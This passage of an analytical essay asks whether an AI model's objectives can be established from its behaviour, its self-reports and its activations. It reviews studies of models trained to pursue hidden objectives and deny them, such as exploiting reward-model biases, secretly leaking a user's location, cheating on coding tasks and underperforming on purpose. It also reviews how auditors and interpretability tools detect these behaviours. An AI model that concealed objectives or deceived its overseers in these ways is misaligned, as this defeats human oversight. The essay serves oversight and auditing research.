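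An animal's objective is often easier to infer than a language model's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what drives an animal in most situations. An observer who assumes that a fox is hungry can work out from its movements where it thinks the hens are. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. One candidate is "reduce training loss" (the error score that training pushes down), but that is like saying a fox wants to spread its genes. Spreading genes may explain how the fox came to have its drives, but the fox doesn't think about it.

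A language model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's, because a description of a new situation may change what the model believes or may just prompt it to play along. A fox's actions show what it believes. In a pure conversation, a model only makes statements, so when two of them conflict, there may be no other action to show which one it believed. Models that use software tools leave more evidence from their actions.

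### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing from such difficulties that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed toward a goal. In their view, a measurement shows only how well some formal model of agents fits the system.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to get hold of it. Each answer raises further questions of the same kind, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can specify a goal precisely enough to settle these questions outside toy examples.

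They are probably right that some of these questions have no answer, as with the keycard. But coarser questions can still have a definite answer. There may be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheese or specifically mozzarella, and still be a fact about whether it is after the cheese or running from a cat. Likewise, it may be indeterminate whether the assistant wants approval from its present graders or from whoever is grading, but whether it is after approval or truth makes a difference to thousands of answers.

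Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether they could identify a system's goal from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups that a straight boundary could separate, but the points came from different distributions. They then trained programs called probes to tell which task a network had learned from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because so many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal.

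The experiment is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. If the two tasks call for different boundaries, anyone could identify a network's task by feeding it points and seeing how it sorts them. Since the weights determine how it sorts them, they must contain the answer in some form, but the probes failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the design of the probes could explain the failure, although two kinds of probe gave the same result. A thousand examples may also have been too few. The experiment does illustrate that networks with the same function can look quite different inside, which is a practical obstacle.

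It also has limited relevance to language models. Sorting points is a goal only in a weak sense, since the networks don't plan or choose between ways of doing it. The probes also take raw weights as input, while researchers looking for goals in language models usually study the activity that a particular input produces.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

A mentalist expects a single state to affect many choices, which can be tested by observing behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number could account for a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. The model had three tasks, with 500 cases each: judging whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, judging from the transcript of a Werewolf game whether a certain player was the werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

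Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Most of these came in sets of three that should lead to the same choice:

- Say yes if the chance of disease is above one in three.
- Treat missing a sick patient as twice as bad as a needless test.
- Take a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise.

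Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model had one degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, about each case, and that its decisions followed a simple rule:

> log-odds of saying yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each prompt has its own *a* and *b*, which stay the same from case to case, and *b* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction is essential because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any behavior if the rule were flexible enough, much as an unrestricted planner could fit any reward function to any policy.

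They estimated *a* and *b* from some cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate even for a type of instruction, or an area, not used in the estimates. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

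These results answer part of the worry about instability. The strongest models responded coherently when the same decision was framed as a threshold, a cost or a bet, whereas weaker ones often accepted a bet only at better odds. But the experiment measured beliefs, and 12 of the 13 decision prompts specified what the model should aim for. An honest assistant and a model that aims to please its grader could both have coherent beliefs about kidney disease and follow instructions about when to recommend a test.

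The remaining decision gives a little more evidence about goals. Suppose a model that has not been told how bad each kind of error is recommends the test whenever it thinks the chance of disease exceeds 10%. If it is choosing sensibly, it treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless test. It might do so because it cares about patients, or because it expects a doctor to approve. A similar study of objectives would have to leave the payoffs out of the prompts, infer a goal from some of the choices and use it to predict the others.

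Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have shown that models really have beliefs. A behaviorist can treat *z* as a convenient summary, and an interpretationist can say that a belief is just a summary this good. A mentalist will take the results as a reason to look for a state that plays the role of *z*, but can't conclude from them that such a state exists, because Block's machine could have produced the same 16 answers.

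### The model or the character?

An objective also has to belong to something, and with a chatbot there are several candidates. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the model, a fixed set of weights, from a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation. A third candidate is the persona, a character such as the helpful assistant, which the model may play in millions of conversations at once. The hardware is a poor candidate because machines in different cities may handle successive replies in one conversation.

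Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to a conversation thread, which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the model as the agent partly because it behaves too differently in different contexts for any single set of desires to fit. The experiment by Smolin and Wilder suggests that something can also change within one model when the case stays the same. They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

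A description can be true of a character and false of whoever plays it. Keeling and Street imagine two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who snaps at Callum's character, a bard, whenever he speaks out of turn. "Wants order at court" predicts nearly everything Roberta says during the game. But Roberta wants to have a good time with a friend, which explains things the queen's desires can't, such as why Roberta would stop playing to discuss the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that there are two minds at the table, not four. As a description of Roberta, "wants order at court" is a predictive surrogate.

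They think chatbots are different, because there may be no Roberta. They cite early evidence that, outside user-assistant conversations, trained models often produce text that makes no sense as the behavior of someone with goals. If so, attributing desires to the character is the best way to predict the conversation, and no deeper desires explain it. On an interpretationist view, the character then has a mind, even if several copies of the model produce its words in turn. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the lasting character as an illusion, because each reply is a separate event and only the transcript connects them. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model's later steps also use the results of its internal processing of earlier text, which carry much more information than the transcript.

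This dispute affects what an auditor should test. If something like Roberta is playing the assistant, the auditor needs situations that would make it stop playing that role. If nothing is, the assistant's preference for truth may be as real as a chatbot's preferences can be, but it could disappear along with the character. Beckmann and Butlin note that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can push it into a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated conversations. A thousand truthful answers from the helpful assistant would be little evidence of what that persona wants, although both run on nearly the same weights.

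## Does asking the system about its goals add evidence?

An auditor who can't infer a model's goals from its behavior could ask the model about them. A language model will answer fluently, but the answer could be wrong, either because the model doesn't know what produces its behavior or because it knows and lies. People's accounts of themselves can be wrong for the same two reasons, and psychologists have spent decades studying the first.

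### People's reasons for their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which interviewers asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of the 52 mentioned position when they explained their choice. When the interviewers suggested that position had influenced them, nearly all of the shoppers denied it. *Stranger than Fiction* uses this study to illustrate confabulation, which means answering a question without access to the answer and without intending to deceive.

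Nisbett and Wilson also recount a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically thought of this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint. Some people had first seen another hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found to be useless. All of them said this hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

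According to Nisbett and Wilson, people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what, not by observing their own minds. One of their studies used a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some readers got a copy without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. Readers who hadn't seen it predicted almost the same effect. On this theory, a person can give the right reason for a choice only because the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

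Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests and had stated their argument in a form that nothing could refute, according to a summary on PhilArchive. The second complaint has some force, because if a mistaken report counts as evidence that people lack access to their reasons, and a correct one shows only that their theories are sometimes right, no report could count in favor of access. Smith and Miller reanalyzed one of the studies, found evidence of access in it, and suggested asking when people have access to their reasons instead of whether they do.

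Researchers can test this by comparing people's descriptions of their own choices with descriptions by well-informed outsiders. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked each participant to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of movies that varied in nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. Participants then said how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. Other people saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy, but their descriptions of how the participant had chosen were less accurate than the participant's own.

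These results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants were shown and knew they were comparing, whereas Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for influences that people would miss. A participant who slightly preferred whichever home was on the right could have done well in the newer study without mentioning that preference. An auditor is often looking for this kind of influence, which the agent wouldn't think to mention.

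### Scoring an explanation by what it helps predict

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it states the considerations that actually produced an output. Nobody has a list of those considerations to check a language model's explanation against. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. Their test has four steps:

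1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A predictor sees the first question, the model's answer and the new case, and predicts what the model will say about the new case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
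4. The model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

*Normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

> NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them) / (1 − accuracy without them)

Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% with them. The explanations raise accuracy by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so NSG is 30%. An improvement from 95% to 96.5% would also give 30%. If the explanations lower accuracy from 80% to 76%, NSG is −20%.

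Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. They averaged the results over five language models used as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with NSG between 11% and 37%. Average NSG was highest for diagnosing diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the shortfall occurs because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but this explained only a small part of it in the two models the researchers checked. For one of them, Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 91%, while the model's explanations achieved 35%.

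Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading. They occurred about 15% of the time with the smallest model and 6% to 9% of the time with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini 3 family. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, that principle still required going straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. A rule of sparing the women would have predicted both choices. Two choices are too few to establish that this was the reason, but they show that the stated principle was not the whole reason.

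### What an outsider can explain

A sensible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Explanations by other models |
|---|---|---|
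| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which the other models didn't see. But the Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and still had an advantage.

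The table also shows that the other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Those models had only the question and the answer, so they had to rely on general knowledge of what makes heart disease or a high income likely. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behavior in the same way.

The remaining tenth need not come from introspection either. A woman's identical twin might explain her choices better than a stranger because the two think alike. Similarly, a model that considers chest pain important when it diagnoses a patient will probably also consider it important when it writes an explanation, even if it has no access to how it reached the diagnosis. The comparison with other model families can't distinguish this consistency from self-knowledge.

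### A helpful explanation can leave out the reason

Suppose someone asks the question-answering assistant whether a bridge can carry a ten-ton truck. It says no and explains that the bridge has a limit of eight tons. A predictor who reads the explanation will correctly expect the assistant to say yes to a seven-ton truck, so the explanation scores well. But if the assistant's objective is to say whatever its graders would accept, it said no because the graders know the limit, and the explanation leaves that reason out. An assistant whose objective is to answer truthfully would have given the same explanation and earned the same score.

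Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that better predictions don't confirm that an explanation gives the true criteria. But they also call an NSG of 1 "perfectly faithful", which is right only if "faithful" means useful for prediction. If it means stating what produced the answer, a false explanation can get a high NSG, as in the bridge example.

A good NSG score is evidence that an explanation identifies the features of the case that affect the answer. The new case differs from the old one in only one or two features, so an explanation that stresses a patient's age will mislead the predictor if age makes no difference to the answer. But an objective isn't a feature of the case. To find out whether the assistant is trying to please its graders, a tester would have to leave the bridge unchanged and change what the assistant believes about the graders, as Højmark and colleagues did with their invented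 documents. The formula allows such cases. If a dataset included them, "my graders would accept this" would become the more useful explanation for the grader-pleaser, and the score would reflect that.

People may also benefit less from an explanation than another language model does. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, an NSG of about 5%. This gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Two language models gained far more on a similar task, about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one.

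Some volunteers relied on details that sounded relevant but weren't. One reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, it would say that police officers have a dangerous job. Hong and Roth claim only that the explanations can be useful, not that they are faithful. For an auditor, the rise in confidence is the more worrying result, because she could read a model's account of itself and feel that she understands the model much better when she can predict it hardly any better than before.

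### Training a model to confess

A model that knows its objective may still hide it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make GPT-4.1 more forthcoming through self-report fine-tuning. They paired each of 385 school-level questions with a correct answer and a false one, making 770 examples. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The model therefore learns to make occasional mistakes and to admit them. The examples don't mention goals or secrets.

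Li and colleagues then planted an objective in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts, and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, the model had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and secretly sent the user's location to an outside email address. When the model had finished, the researchers asked it whether it had a hidden objective.

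When asked, the ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, while the retrained model nearly always confessed to one it had. The ordinary model's F1 score was 0 and the retrained model's was 0.98, where a score close to 1 requires that nearly all hidden objectives lead to confessions and nearly all confessions are true. When the retrained model had no hidden objective, it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the retrained model revealed as much even when it had an innocent cover story available.

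It is surprising that learning to admit mistakes about school subjects carries over to admitting secret objectives. Li and colleagues found that most of the effect disappeared if the model learned only to admit false answers that someone else had written and attributed to it. They also trained it on very hard questions that it consistently got wrong. Learning to admit which answers were actually false had little effect, but learning to admit which ones it *believed* were false restored much of the original effect. This suggests that the training strengthened the connection between what the model believes and what it says.

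The training also made the model less obedient in general, which may explain part of the result, because the model had to disobey an instruction to confess. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the retrained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think the drop in obedience contributed but probably wasn't the main cause.

A bigger limitation is that the model could read its objective in the prompt. In another version of the experiment, the ordinary GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks and the retrained model answered questions about the transcripts. The retrained model detected hidden objectives only slightly less well than when it had done the tasks itself. The method therefore makes a model more honest about information it can already read. An objective acquired in training doesn't appear in any text the model can read. Li and colleagues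 warn that their results might not extend to such objectives, because a model might pursue one without being able to put it into words.

### False confessions

Honesty doesn't help if the model is mistaken about itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model that nobody had given a hidden objective. It falsely confessed on four, saying that it had a hidden objective, a goal it wasn't meant to disclose to users, a hidden goal related to how people evaluate it, and an objective to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly. But it answered no when asked whether it had a *secret* objective.

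Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. For 11 of the questions, answering truthfully meant confessing to something this training had instilled. The trained model gave a false denial on eight of them. Its answers matched the ordinary model's on eight of the 11, and on two of the other three, only the ordinary model confessed. The trained model also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. An auditor with only these answers would have no good way to tell which of the two models had the planted objective.

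Llama 3.3 is an old and fairly weak model, and newer ones seem to do better. When asked about bad habits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing academic citations, Llama falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time on four sets of 40 questions. Two recent Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

Even a low rate of false confessions can make many confessions false if hidden objectives are rare. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden objective and always admits it when an auditor asks. If 1% of the other models confess falsely, about half of all confessions will be true. If 20% of them confess falsely, only about 5% of confessions will be true.

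Denials are hard to interpret too. When the trained Llama denied exploiting reward models, it might have been lying, or it might not have known. Showing that it lied would require showing that it believed the opposite of what it said. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because finding out what a model believes is itself a kind of lie detection. They instead trained models that mention their secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One of them reasons that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word endings when it translates her sentence into French, but tells her that it has no information about her gender. Its denial is therefore probably a lie. But a collection of such models includes only liars that reveal their secrets in their reasoning, and these may be easier to catch than other liars.

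### Training reports and behavior to agree

If a model's account of itself doesn't match its behavior, developers can train the model until the two match. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a model describes how it handles a certain kind of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately responds to a request of that kind. The model earns a reward if a panel of language models judges that the description and the response are consistent. Training can change the descriptions to fit the behavior (explanation training) or the behavior to fit the descriptions (behavior training).

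Pres and colleagues applied both explanation training and behavior training to Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, the model's descriptions slightly misled a predictor of which requests it would refuse (NSG of −9%). Explanation training raised NSG to 81%. Behavior training reduced the share of harmful requests that got past the model's safeguards from 15% to 0.5%, but NSG fell to −29% because the descriptions stayed as vague as before. Combining the two gave an NSG of 66%, and 3.5% of harmful requests got past the safeguards.

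These improvements are useful, but they limit what agreement between a report and behavior can show. Explanation training selects for self-descriptions that fit the model's behavior, much as Findeis and colleagues recovered descriptions that fit people's choices. The resulting description can predict behavior very well, but because it was selected for that fit, the fit can't also confirm that it names the model's real reason.

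Training a model to act on its stated rule raises a different difficulty. Suppose a man who is always late tells his new colleagues that he is punctual, and then starts arriving on time so that they won't catch him out. His statement now predicts his behavior, but his colleagues still can't tell whether he values punctuality or only his reputation. Similarly, the trained model may follow the rule for its own sake or because consistency earned a reward.

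Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of self-knowledge. Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and chance of landing heads. They taught it to state that chance for half of the coins. For another 40, they used consistency training, which rewarded the model for stating a chance that fitted its own flips. For the last ten, they trained it only to produce flips. The chances it stated for those ten, which nobody had taught it to report, still matched its flips fairly well, with an R² of 0.64 (1 is a perfect match), up from 0.24 before the consistency training. But a coin's bias is a very simple fact, and the model could perhaps have estimated it by simulating a few flips.

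Training for consistency can also reward empty descriptions. Pres and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves often drifted toward the principle "be safe", which fits almost anything. A model could also earn a perfect score by refusing every request and saying so. The researchers prevented this with extra rewards and a stricter format for the descriptions. But they can't reward a model for describing behavior that never comes up in training, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviors.

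### Can a report be independent evidence?

Suppose the developers ask the assistant whether it aims to tell the truth or to please its graders. An assistant that aims to tell the truth will say so. One that aims to please its graders will treat the question as another test item and give the same reply, because that is the answer they would accept. The reply therefore adds nothing to what the developers already knew. A report is evidence for one objective over another only if the agent would be more likely to give it with that objective.

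A confession would give the developers stronger evidence. An assistant that cares about the truth has no reason to say that it only wants approval, so the developers should take such a confession seriously, provided that assistants of this type rarely confess falsely. They can measure the rate of false confessions on models with no planted objective, as Cooney and colleagues did. It is harder to learn how often a model with a hidden objective would confess, because planted objectives may be easier for a model to report than ones that arise by accident.

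A report is also not independent if the agent bases it on its own past behavior. A man who says "I must like jazz, because I keep buying jazz records" has concluded only what anyone who saw his shelves could. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on introspection, notes that this possibility is difficult to rule out completely, even when people's reports are accurate. The comparisons with outsiders partly address it. In the study by Morris and colleagues, observers had seen every choice and still did worse than the participants, which suggests that the participants were drawing on something other than their choices. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the other models had seen only one answer each, so their slight disadvantage is weaker evidence. A stronger test would first show them hundreds of the model's answers.

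Reports may be most useful when they mention something nobody has thought to test. Even Friedman allowed that businessmen's answers could suggest leads. Suppose the assistant says it tends to approve a program if a reviewer would be unlikely to find the flaw in it. The developers could plant some flaws that reviewers usually find and others that they usually miss, choosing them so that the assistant finds both kinds equally easily when nobody is grading it. If it approves mainly the programs whose flaws reviewers miss, its report has helped the developers find a pattern that 1,000 ordinary questions would not have revealed. They would then have good reason to reject "tell the truth" as its objective, with most of the evidence coming from the new test.

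## Does evidence from inside the system settle it?

Developers of a language model don't have to rely on its answers, because they can also record its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text. These numbers are hard to interpret. To test their methods for interpreting them, researchers have auditors look for objectives deliberately planted in a model.

### Finding what someone planted

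In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known audit of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the audited model was trained. It began as a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The model was then trained to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its planted objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, so it closely resembles the assistant that says what its graders accept.

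Four teams of people who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But people can't repeat the investigation once they know the objective, so researchers have started to use AI agents as auditors.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for such agents to audit, planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. The behaviors include flattering the user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and steering conversations so that the user becomes attached. Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about invented tests in which the model had shown the behavior. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective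 than the other.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior. It audited every model 16 times with each tool. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | No | 58.0% |
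| The model writes the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| The model continues a reply that someone else began | No | 51.6% |
| Changes to activations push the model toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs, and all three relied on a helper model to write many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than plain chat. They seem to work by taking the model out of its usual role. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how the model treated people from different companies. None of the tools that used activations helped with this behavior.

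Those tools did help with models that had learned from documents and had the less effective training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models with the more effective training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. For models that had that training and had learned from demonstrations, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

Some of the failures were the auditors' fault. One planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. A tool correctly reported activity related to the format of programming competitions, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. So a tool's low score doesn't show that the activations lacked the information. The tool that pushed models toward honesty failed because it often made them admit to misbehavior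 they didn't have, and the auditors followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier audit in which access to outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### What a correct guess shows

The researchers know what they trained a model to do, but not whether it learned to do it for the reason they had in mind. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior, and every model showed the behavior more strongly than the original model did. They also point out that models often confessed before they were trained not to, which suggests that the models were aware of their behavior. This second argument is weaker for the models trained on documents describing the behavior, because they could confess by repeating what they had read.

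These checks establish a pattern of behavior, which is usually all the auditor has to find. An auditor who guesses "always flatters the user" succeeds whether the model flatters from habit or because it wants something from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and the system prompt during the audit told the models that they were PRISM-4. The auditor may therefore have learned about the character rather than the model, just as someone watching the Dungeons and Dragons game would learn that the Ruthless Queen wants order at court.

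The model that Marks and colleagues trained is harder to audit, because an auditor has to work out why it adds chocolate to recipes, not just that it does. In their audits of this model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a report as successful if it established that the model *knew* its habits matched documented biases of reward models. But the model could know this and still have those habits for another reason, just as a pupil may know that examiners like underlined headings but underline them only because his mother taught him to.

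If the model also acts on the five biases left out of the second stage, a general aim of pleasing reward models can explain its behavior, but 47 separate habits can't.

An auditor of an ordinary model also has nobody to tell her which of her ten guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because this kind of narrow training changes only a small part of what goes on inside a model.

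### The reproduction test, one level down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to turn activations into ordinary language. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record an activation at one layer of the model, usually somewhat past the middle.
2. The first model, the verbalizer, receives this activation and writes a few short passages about it.
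3. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

> 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

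A score of 0 means that the text was no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is the same kind of test that researchers apply to goal descriptions, with the text in place of the description, the reconstructor in place of the predictor, and an activation to reproduce instead of an answer. The score has a built-in baseline, which reproduction accuracy often lacks. But the test has the same weakness, because a good score shows that the text contains enough for this reconstructor to reproduce the activation, and the text could do that without being true or even readable. In some early trials, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the score went up.

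To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a passage. The verbalizer therefore started from another model's guesses about what such a report should look like, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. To check whether the two models shared a private code, they also paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

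Many claims in the texts are nevertheless false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced a text naming a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a text lowered the reconstruction score more than deleting a false one, but only on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes over details, and to give more weight to claims that recur from one word to the next.

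They can count these errors by comparing the text with the passage. They can't check claims about what the model believes or wants this way, so those claims need other support, such as evidence from training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts suggested that it had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

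Intervention experiments provide other support. In one, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the texts did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is much better evidence than a reconstruction score, because it shows that something corresponding to the text influenced the answer. It's also close to what the developers of the question-answering assistant would want to know. But the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and it did not seem to occur at all in the public version of the model.

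The texts still need interpretation. In another case, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The texts referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate method supported part of their account by showing that the model had worked out its answer before it used the tool.

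The researchers also tested whether the texts could reveal a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. The texts indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed any. More realistic prompts mostly lowered the percentage and never raised it. We would expect this if the texts track what the model suspects, but the researchers warn that the percentages can't be read as degrees of belief.

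Auditors with this tool could identify why Marks and colleagues' model behaved as it did without seeing its training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this. However, the result depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced texts about reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who had looked only at the later layer might have concluded that the model had a collection of odd habits.

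By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools of this kind to monitor its models. Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and toward work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey describes turning activations into text as tractable but not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Anthropic's team changed direction partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more.

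### A goal on a map

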